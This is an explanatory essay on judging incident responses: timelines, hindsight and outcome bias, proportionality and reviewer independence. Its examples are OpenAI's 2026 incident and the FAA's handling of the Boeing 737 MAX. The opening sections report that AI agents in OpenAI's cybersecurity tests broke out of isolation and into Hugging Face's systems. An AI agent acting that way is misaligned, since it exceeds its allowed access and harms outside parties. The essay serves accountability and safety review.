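# Reviewing the response to a safety incident: timeliness, proportionality and independence

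## What a review of an incident response judges

After a safety incident, a response review examines what the responders knew, decided and did. Aviation, nuclear power, public health and cybersecurity have a history of such reviews, and AI companies now face them too. The reviewer asks whether the responders acted soon enough and whether they did too much or too little for the risk. Both answers depend on the staff, tools and money the responders had. Someone also has to decide who may judge the response, because the organisation with the best records is usually the one under review.

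A recent case at OpenAI illustrates what such a judgement involves. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity during a test of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. The on-call staff investigated, traced the activity to the test and advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described both events in a technical report in August 2026 and conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

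Those facts alone don't show whether the advice of 27 June was wrong. A fair reviewer would want to compare the alert with the others from that week and learn how many of those were false alarms. The reviewer would also need to know whether the staff on call knew that agents had already behaved oddly in May, what they thought the agents might do next, and how likely they thought it was. Other relevant facts are whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves or only advised, what would have been lost by stopping it, and whether anyone considered a milder step. Most of this is missing from the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, readers know what the staff advised but can't tell whether the advice was sensible.

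### Response, cause and liability

An investigation into causes works backwards from the failure to find out why the agents behaved as they did and why their isolation failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for this kind of work after the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, asking what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Aviation has long had international rules for cause investigations. Such an investigation could fully explain the failure without judging the decision of 27 June. Causes and response do overlap, since a slow response lets harm grow and so becomes one of its causes. But a well-run organisation can still mishandle a failure nobody foresaw, and good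 responders can limit the harm when a careless organisation has a failure.

A negligence trial is narrower than a review of an incident response. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, list what someone suing for negligence in the United States must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by that breach caused damage. A response reviewer does not need to find damage, and can fault a reckless decision that happened to turn out well or clear a careful one that ended in disaster. The reviewer can also make findings about many people and recommend changes, whereas a court has to decide for one side. Reviewers can still learn from negligence law, because courts face the same awkward task of judging a decision after everyone knows how it ended.

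### The chain of times

Most of the early work in a response review goes into building a timeline with seven points. The first is a precursor, an earlier event or warning that showed the same weakness. The next is the start of the incident. Detection is when a monitor or a person first registers a sign of the incident, and recognition is when someone with authority to act understands what the sign means. Containment is when the incident is stopped from spreading. For AI systems, the word also covers isolation meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Notification is when the organisation tells affected parties, authorities or the public, and restoration is when it returns to normal operation.

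The gaps between events are more informative than the total time, because a delay in each tends to have its own kind of explanation.

| Gap | What a long delay usually points to |
|---|---|
| Precursor to start | Nobody recorded the warning, passed it on, or had the job of fixing the weakness |
| Start to detection | Monitors that miss this kind of event, or alarm thresholds that are too high |
| Detection to recognition | Too many false alarms, too little expertise on shift, or a sign that never reached anyone with authority |
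| Recognition to containment | No power to stop things, no rehearsed way of doing it, or reluctance to pay for the interruption |
| Recognition to notification | Doubt about how far the harm goes, legal caution, or fear for the organisation's reputation |
| Containment to restoration | Deep damage, a lack of spare equipment, or deliberate care before restarting |

Long gaps are places to start looking. A long gap before detection can also mean the event was very hard to see, and a long gap before restoration may reflect well on the organisation.

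The points need not come in this order either. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed the activity it later connected to the break-in, so one company's notification came before the other's detection. The measured response time also depends heavily on which event the reviewer counts as detection. OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July, its realisation that its own agents were probably involved to 20 July, and its public disclosure to 21 July. By those dates, it moved fast. A reviewer who treats the alert of 27 June as the detection, rather than as a precursor, gets 23 days to recognition instead of one. There are arguments for either choice, but it settles much of the verdict, so the reviewer ought to defend it openly.

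### Judging by what people knew at the time

Under the decision-time standard, a reviewer judges a decision by what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have known, when making it. A responder who never opened the log is not excused for not knowing what was in it. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that American negligence law has the same rule, which requires judges and jurors to assess precautions by what the defendant should have known at the time, regardless of what has been learned since. Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advised staff who review cases to consider what information was available at the time before giving feedback on a decision.

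Two different errors make this hard to do, and *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, distinguishes them. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, so a reviewer misjudges the odds. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, so even a reviewer who judges the odds correctly may mark the decision down because it ended badly.

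The classic evidence on hindsight is Fischhoff's 1975 psychology paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was for a British victory, which went from 33.8% to 57.2%.

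Fischhoff accepted that people can learn something real from how events turn out, for instance when a judge has met several similar cases. So he ran two more experiments in which the ending should have made no difference. In one, 80 students who had read an ending tried to answer as they would have without it, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In the other, with 94 students, those who knew an ending tried to guess how students who did not know it had answered, which is very nearly a reviewer's job. The rise there was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

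The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won gave weight to a line about officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses", while those who read that the Gurkhas won found it rather irrelevant. Similarly, a precursor that stands out in August may have looked like any other alert in June. Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that one inspiration for his work was Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which described how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that noise had obscured before the attack.

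The exact numbers are less certain, and I would not treat 10.8 points as a constant of human judgement. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the version in which people try to ignore the ending. The atlas records the other two as failures, including a preregistered 2025 study by Seda and colleagues.

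But the bias has also appeared in many other settings. Kamin and Rachlinski's examples include surgeons appraising operations, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied the other error by testing whether people rate a decision lower for its bad result even when they know the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes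 ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had kept the outcome out of their ratings, and all four were mistaken.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 people judge bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have hidden knowledge. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated a bet about 10 points higher when it won than when it lost. They also rated a refusal to bet about 5 points higher if the bet would have lost. In the last of the five experiments, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards on their behalf. In one version, the fellow student drew from a deck of unknown make-up, lost, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck and lost again. Twelve of 29 students became less willing to trust this person. Only one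 of 29 became less willing when the draws won, although switching away from a deck that has just won is the worse decision.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these experiments with 692 people online and found the effect again. Their larger sample gives stronger evidence of outcome bias than the original experiment, which tested 20 students.

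Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence about a decision. If a reviewer cannot find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and it may be the only evidence available. The outcome should count for less when there is a better record of what the decision-maker knew at the time. They also note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A reviewer who sees only the bad outcomes cannot tell how often the same choice ended harmlessly.

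Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment came closest to a real review. Their 76 Stanford undergraduates heard a half-hour recording about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter to raise it if the river threatened to flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring made sense if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the winter. The rest heard the same testimony as a trial after a flood, with an instruction to use only the information available when the city made its choice. Before the flood, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. After it, 29 of 51 (57%) held that the city should have done so. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* concludes that the standard of ordinary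 care in tending a bridge should be the same before and after the bridge is damaged.

The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The students decided alone, heard nothing about the burden of proof, and may have thought of blame more readily at a trial than at a hearing. Among students who reached the same verdict, estimates of the flood risk hardly differed before and after the flood. Some of them may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match it. Reviewers could arrive at a probability in their report the same way.

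### Remedies

About half of the students at the trial also heard a warning about hindsight. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer invited them to imagine that no flood had come. Of the students who heard the warning, 56.0% found against the city, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

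By 1995, other researchers had reported similarly disappointing results. In Kamin and Rachlinski's survey of the field, urging people to try harder, making the task matter to them personally, rewarding unbiased answers and telling them about the bias did not help. The methods that worked had people state reasons why another outcome might have occurred or list facts supporting each possible outcome, but even these only reduced the bias. Some lawyers have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the conduct before they learn of the harm. Split trials may lower the liability that juries assign, but jurors can still guess from the existence of a trial that something went wrong.

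The terms of reference (the written statement of what a review may examine, with what powers and by when) can tell reviewers to avoid hindsight, but this will probably achieve nothing. Requiring them to write down how each decision could have ended differently might help a little. A log entry from the day itself, with reasons and rough odds, is more useful than either because people misremember what they thought. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Responders interviewed after an incident may misremember their own thinking in the same way.

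A reviewer could also give outside experts the file as it stood when the responders decided, mixed with files on alerts that led to no incident, and ask what they would have done. This would resemble the planning hearing in the Duluth study, though none of these experiments tested it on incident responders.

### Proportionality

The 10% threshold in the Duluth case comes from a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. Liability depends, he wrote, on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. A version for incident response needs one more term. Acting is warranted when

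p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of harm if nobody acts, L is the size of the harm, e is the share of it that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The left side is the harm that responders can expect to avert. Hand's version has no e, which amounts to assuming that the precaution works. In an incident that is often the doubtful part, since a late or narrow step may prevent only some of the damage.

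In an invented case, stopping a test costs $200,000 and would prevent all of a possible $10 million harm, so e = 1. The threshold is $200,000 divided by $10 million, or 2%. If a team has good grounds to put the risk at 1%, stopping would mean spending $200,000 to avert an expected $100,000 of harm, so continuing is defensible. At 5%, the expected harm is $500,000, and continuing is not defensible.

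Suppose the harm occurs and a reviewer asks whether it would have been worth $200,000 to prevent a $10 million loss, without noticing that this question sets p to 1. The loss is fifty times the cost of stopping, so the team that estimated 1% looks as foolish as the team that estimated 5%. Even if hindsight only doubles the reviewer's estimate, 1% becomes 2%, which is the break-even point, and a defensible decision looks borderline. Doubling is plausible, since in Fischhoff's first experiment the estimated probability of one outcome was 6.3% among students who had read no ending and 12.3% among those who believed it had happened.

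Responders also have options besides stopping and carrying on. Suppose the team could prevent half the harm by cutting off the test's network access, at a cost of $10,000. The table gives each option's cost plus the harm still expected under it.

| Probability of harm | Continue | Cut access | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $260,000 | $200,000 |

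Cutting access is worth its cost at any probability above 0.2%, and it is a better choice than a full stop up to 3.8%. The decision of the team at 1% is now harder to defend, because the team could have halved the risk for very little money. A full stop at 3% passes the simple test but is heavier than necessary. A partial step also gives the team time to find out more about p, a benefit that is not included in the table.

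An excessive response is also a failure, and harsh reviewers can cause it. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that if courts overestimate in hindsight how likely an accident was, people will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a colleague blamed for missing one alert has a good reason to shut everything down at the next one.

The inequality leaves out several things that matter in practice. Responders seldom know p. If they believe only that it lies between 0.5% and 10%, and the threshold falls within that range, the reviewer should ask how quickly and easily they could have narrowed the range. Reviewers may judge people in this position harshly. Students in Baron and Hershey's experiments tended to rate physicians as less competent when studies disagreed about the risk of an operation, whether or not the patient lived.

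Some harm is also irreversible. A company can restart a test the next day, at some expense, but it cannot recall stolen data, which is a reason to stop at a lower probability of harm while waiting for better information. The harm may also fall on outsiders. OpenAI reported no impact on its own customers' data, whereas Hugging Face lost credentials and private code. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and carry on when the total losses favour stopping, so the reviewer has to include outsiders' losses.

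### What the responders had to work with

Resource limits are limits on the staff, tools, money, information and authority that responders had. A reviewer has to consider two questions about them. The first is whether the people on shift could have done better with what they had. The judgement of 27 June, for example, depends heavily on whether OpenAI's on-call staff had the power to stop the run. The second is whether the organisation's earlier decisions about what not to buy, staff or rehearse were reasonable when it made them.

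The Duluth bridge case belongs entirely to the second level. There was no operator to raise the bridge on the night of the flood, so a review can judge only the city's decision, months earlier, to save $100,000. The decision-time standard applies to that decision too, using the date it was made, the people who made it and the values of p, L and C at that time. A review can excuse the night shift because of a shortage and still hold the board responsible for that shortage.

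Organisations sometimes have a motive to keep the levels apart. "The team did everything it could with what it had" may be true and still hide a decision to leave the team short of resources. A firm may find it just as convenient to discipline a technician for lacking a tool that it refused to buy. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to harshly criticise people for errors in a fallible system without admitting the fallibility and doing something about it. But some shortages are nobody's choice, so before blaming the people who held the budget, a reviewer should establish how much money there was and what else it had to pay for.

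### Who does the judging

Independence is the reviewer's freedom from the party under review. It has six parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

- Appointment: who chooses the reviewer, and who can dismiss them?
- Payment: who pays, and does the reviewer hope for more work from the same client?
- Scope: who decides which dates, events and people the review covers?
- Access: can the reviewer demand raw records and interviews, or only read what the organisation hands over?
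- Analysis: does the reviewer work from the evidence to their own conclusions, or check someone else's account?
- Publication: who decides whether and when the findings appear, and what to cut from them?

Scope is easy to overlook because an honest review can still cover the wrong period. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is one example. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes a statement that they took no payment from OpenAI. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

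OpenAI set the dates, however. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the same week as the period OpenAI had defined. Redwood Research's publication of the same title (2026) lists a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, which would include the alert. On either set of dates, the investigators were there to study how the agents behaved, not how staff handled the alert. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing its own processes for responding to such incidents.

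## The Boeing 737 MAX: the response between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, bringing the total number of deaths to 346. Between the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the aircraft, let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote part of its software. Reviewers can examine this decision more closely than most because they have the risk estimate that FAA engineers made in December 2018.

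The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It could do this repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was faulty, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Few MAX pilots knew the system existed, because Boeing had asked to take MCAS out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed.

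Most of these details and the dates below come from the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report, written by its Democratic majority staff.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes |
| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency directive to airlines |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 27 November | Boeing tells American Airlines pilots to expect a fix in perhaps six weeks |
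| 3 December | FAA engineers prepare their risk analysis |
| 13 February 2019 | The FAA's Seattle office and Boeing sign a schedule for the fix |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 11 March | China grounds the aircraft; the FAA announces that it may keep flying |
| 13 March | Canada and the United States ground it |

### The emergency directive

In its directive, the FAA listed nine signs of a faulty sensor, such as mismatched speed readings or a shaking control column. If pilots noticed one of these while the stabiliser (the tail surface that holds the nose up or down) moved by itself, they were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant switching off the electric motor and adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

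FAA engineers had named MCAS in a draft, but a manager told them to take the name out. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later explained to the committee that the role of MCAS was still unclear and that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, called the directive "clearly insufficient". She argued that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and the FAA had not required any training.

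The worry about confusion may have been reasonable on 7 November. On 10 November, Boeing described MCAS to every airline flying the MAX, and newspapers around the world soon reported it. The worry was much less reasonable after that, and the FAA could have reissued the directive, naming MCAS.

The FAA could also have required training. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020) records that Canada adopted the FAA's directive in November 2018 and was the only country to add new procedures and extra crew training. No accident tested the Canadian measures, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. But they show that a regulator with the same directive could do more than issue a reminder without grounding the aircraft.

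### How the FAA estimated the risk

The engineers assessed the MAX using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA relies on TARAM calculations to decide whether an airliner has an unsafe condition and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

1. The engineers estimated how much flying the fleet would do, assuming that it would grow to 4,800 aircraft.
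2. They estimated how often a sensor would fail in a way that set off MCAS.
3. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, even with the emergency directive.
4. They assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

Multiplying the first three gives the number of crashes, and multiplying that by the fourth gives the number of deaths. The engineers expected that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The House committee's report puts that life at 30 years, or about one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, or about one every three years.

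The third step greatly affects the answer. If one fault in 100 leads to a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 faults over the life of the fleet. If pilots failed to cope with one fault in ten, those faults would cause 154 crashes.

The TARAM analysis in effect helped to set how long airlines could fly the aircraft before a fix was ready. The FAA did not use it to choose between flying and grounding. The agency had already decided by 7 November to require a design change, according to its written answers in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing. The analysis was meant to help a review board of specialists in Seattle reduce the risk. In February 2019 the manager of the Seattle office and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed what the FAA called a "TARAM-derived" schedule for the correction. The FAA expected the fix to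 be ready in July 2019.

Records of who saw the figures and when are poor. The FAA listed presentations to the review board on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. A Boeing representative attended all three as an observer. The House report dates the analysis to 3 December, after the first presentation. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the agency declined to tell the committee who else had received the analysis before the second crash.

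### Whether it was reasonable to keep flying

The relevant risk in the FAA's decision was the chance of a crash before July 2019. The figure of 15 crashes assumed a far larger fleet than the one then in service and decades of flying with no repair, which nobody at the FAA proposed. Critics often describe the decision as if the FAA had accepted 15 crashes. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, accused the agency of having "rolled the dice" despite its own calculations.

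The published figures allow a rough estimate. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The actual fleet, which had reached 387 aircraft by March 2019, would accumulate about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months from December to July. The table shows how the expected number of crashes changes with the share of faults that pilots fail to handle.

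| Faults that pilots fail to handle | Crashes over the fleet's life | Crashes expected before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 770 | 1.2 |

These figures are approximate. The December fleet was smaller than 387, which biases the last column upward. Many of the 4,800 aircraft would have entered service late and flown for less than 30 years, which biases it downward, perhaps by half. On the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was probably between 2% and 5%.

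The best case for the FAA is that requiring a new design while letting the aircraft fly for a few more months was a coherent response to its risk estimate. A risk of that size might not justify grounding hundreds of aircraft for seven months, particularly when the agency had already warned pilots and ordered a repair. But it would still be far too high to leave uncorrected. Regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and if each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's estimate comes to about 36 in a billion.

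However, the numbers depended on the assumption that only 1% of crews would fail to handle an MCAS misfire, and the evidence for that was weak even in December 2018. MCAS had misfired on two flights by then, both by the same Lion Air aircraft. One crew landed safely and the other crashed the next day. If the 1% figure were right, the chance of a crash in two such events would be about 2%. Those crews had not read the directive, so the FAA could expect later crews to do better. But it was counting on the directive, a short notice that did not mention MCAS or require training, to raise the success rate from one in two to 99 in 100.

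Two other facts weakened the assumption. During the Lion Air flight the pilots faced several alarms at once, which can slow people down as they work out what is wrong. Also, ten aviation authorities, in a joint review quoted in the House report, could not find studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and they thought the three seconds it allowed for pilots to react might not be appropriate.

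Boeing had better evidence. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and judged the result "catastrophic". Another pilot, helped by a colleague, needed about four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the danger of a slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA.

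Boeing and the FAA therefore fare differently under the decision-time standard. Boeing had the test result on file when it assured customers and regulators that pilots could cope, even if its senior managers had not read it. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the committee that he learned of the test only while preparing for his interview in 2020. The FAA apparently did not have the result, but it could have run a similar test. In May 2019, members of a technical board set up by the FAA flew the accident scenarios in a Boeing simulator with the old software. The FAA could probably have arranged this in December 2018, using ordinary airline crews who had read the directive but were not told what to expect. A few sessions would not have produced a precise failure rate, but they could have shown that 1% was badly wrong.

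### The FAA's defence

At the hearing, Dickson argued that the FAA had acted on the information available and "really didn't know what the root cause" of the Lion Air accident was. He also mentioned problems with the crew's performance and the aircraft's maintenance, and said the accident would not have happened if any of these had gone differently. In his later written answers, he gave a fuller account, saying the FAA knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had misled the flight computer, which then pushed the nose down through MCAS.

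A final investigation can take a year, so a regulator cannot wait to know the full cause before acting. By Dickson's account, the FAA understood MCAS's role well enough to order a new design, but its public statements were more tentative. The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis* reports that on 13 November 2018 the FAA and Boeing said they were evaluating the need for changes, although the FAA later claimed to have settled on a design change six days earlier.

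Bahrami defended the decision on different grounds. He told committee staff that the cockpit's design had always relied on pilots to step in, and that what the FAA learned after the crash did not alarm him. His argument has some force, because every pilot learns to deal with a runaway stabiliser, and Dickson, who had flown several types of airliner, testified that he had experienced one. But it assumes that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, which was in doubt.

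The directive also proved to be an incomplete remedy. Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019 showed that the crew of flight 302 had turned off the electric motor, as the procedure required, and then could not turn the stabiliser by hand. At high speed, air pressure makes the trim wheel very hard to move. In terms of the proportionality test, the FAA had overestimated e, the share of the harm that its action would prevent. A fair reviewer could ask whether anyone at the FAA had tried the procedure at high speed before relying on it for the whole fleet, but would not count the details of flight 302 against a decision made in December.

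The FAA also had options short of grounding. It could have named MCAS, required simulator training, or stopped Boeing from delivering more aircraft until the repair was ready. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes, and each one added to the exposure. The expected date of the repair also slipped from perhaps early January to July. Any estimate of the interim risk should have risen with the delay, which was a natural time to reconsider the less drastic steps.

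The two organisations moved slowly on training as well. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX need only read about MCAS. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA official in charge of training standards agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it might not qualify for such a light requirement.

The FAA's decision not to ground the MAX in December was defensible given its own figures. Its failure to test the 1% assumption or take the cheaper precautions is much harder to defend, and a reviewer could have concluded this even if the Ethiopian flight had landed safely.

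### The three days after the second crash

The FAA told other regulators on 11 March that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act. By the next day, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify doing so.

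On an urgent call on the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff compared the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft and showed that they were similar. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS activates only when they are. Bahrami immediately recommended a grounding to Elwell. The FAA ordered it that afternoon, within hours of recognising the link between the crashes.

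The FAA's consistent rule was to ground an aircraft only when data showed it was unsafe. This protects airlines from a shutdown after every crash that looks similar to an earlier one. But on 10 March the FAA already knew that the MAX had an unrepaired fault that could cause this kind of accident, and it had its own estimate of how often that would happen. The foreign regulators that acted first probably had neither, since DeFazio said the analysis had stayed within the FAA and Boeing. Better evidence was also likely to arrive within days, so a temporary grounding would have cost airlines little if the second crash had another cause. No MAX crashed during the delay, but that was luck and shouldn't count in the FAA's favor.

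The repair was much harder than Boeing had told the pilots in November. Work after the grounding identified seven safety issues that played a role in the two accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The aircraft was still grounded in September 2020, when the House committee published its report.

### What each review examined

Several groups reviewed the MAX, but few of them looked at the response to the Lion Air crash.

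| Review | Who set it up | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | The committee itself | Design, certification and the response |
| Inspector General's timeline | The Transportation Secretary and members of Congress | Events before and after the Lion Air crash |
| Joint review by ten authorities | The FAA | Certification of the flight controls |
| Technical Advisory Board | The FAA | Boeing's proposed repair |
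| Draft by the FAA's Boeing oversight office | The FAA | The office's own work on MCAS |

The joint review had a good claim to independence. A former chair of the US accident investigation board led it, and its members came from nine foreign authorities as well as the FAA and NASA. Its terms did not include the decision to keep the aircraft flying, but its findings about FAA staffing bear on that decision. The FAA had very few specialists in human behaviour on its certification staff, so it was poorly placed to question an assumption about how pilots would react. The review also found that the agency had only about 45 people in the office overseeing some 1,500 Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA replied that the 45 oversaw Boeing's system and not 1,500 individuals.

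The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published a timeline and made no recommendations, although the Inspector General could have judged the response. Courthouse News reported the OIG's finding that FAA staff involved in test flights had heard about changes to the flight controls, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. A later OIG report dealt with weaknesses in certification and in the delegation of work to Boeing.

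In *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General’s Boeing* (2020), carried by Air Freight News, the committee's two senior Republicans argued that the FAA had followed its process and that the fault lay in assumptions it now had to re-examine. But the Democratic staff called the immediate response to the Lion Air crash a "tremendous miscalculation". Both could be right, since an agency can follow its rules and still misjudge a risk. The committee could obtain hundreds of thousands of pages and question officials at length, but its members were politicians who began work after the second crash, and its report contains a lot of hindsight.

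The FAA's internal draft, dated 8 February 2019, shows what can happen when an office reviews itself. FAA staff found that Boeing had complied with the rules and that some assumptions could be improved, but saw nothing that required correction. An employee printed the draft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA never finished it. The agency would let committee staff read it only remotely.

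Congress later ordered a review of TARAM after questions about the December analysis, as Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX* reported. The National Academies made thirteen recommendations. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* highlighted the criticism that the FAA had published its national guidance for the method in a single handbook. Outsiders had little chance of checking the FAA's calculations.

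### The international rules for accident investigation

Accident investigations follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. Its investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based, can send representatives.

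The annex also sets deadlines. Investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If they miss that date, they issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. An authority that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to say what action it will take, or explain why it won't act.

Indonesia published its preliminary report on 27 November 2018, a day before the first deadline. The report contained no analysis, and investigators had not yet recovered the cockpit voice recorder, as the House Transportation Committee (2019) noted in a briefing paper. The final report followed in October 2019, about a year after the crash. Preliminary reports give regulators facts early, but regulators have to decide for themselves what those facts mean for aircraft still in service. Annex 13 does not require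 anyone to review that decision afterwards.

The duty to answer a recommendation is also weaker than it may sound. In September 2019 the US investigators asked the FAA to make Boeing check its assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. When the House committee asked about progress, the FAA replied that it was still reviewing the recommendation and had no timeline for Boeing to comply. It did promise not to return the MAX to service until Boeing complied.

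### The party system

The US investigating authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which some people want to copy for AI. It is separate from the FAA and cannot fine anyone or order a change. It has a small staff, so it invites organisations with useful expertise to join an investigation as "parties". These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, and by law the FAA always takes part. The NTSB does not admit lawyers or insurers as parties.

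Party specialists help establish the facts, working in groups under an NTSB investigator to examine, for example, the engines or the flight controls. NTSB staff then analyze the facts without them, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. Parties may submit proposed conclusions, which the board can reject.

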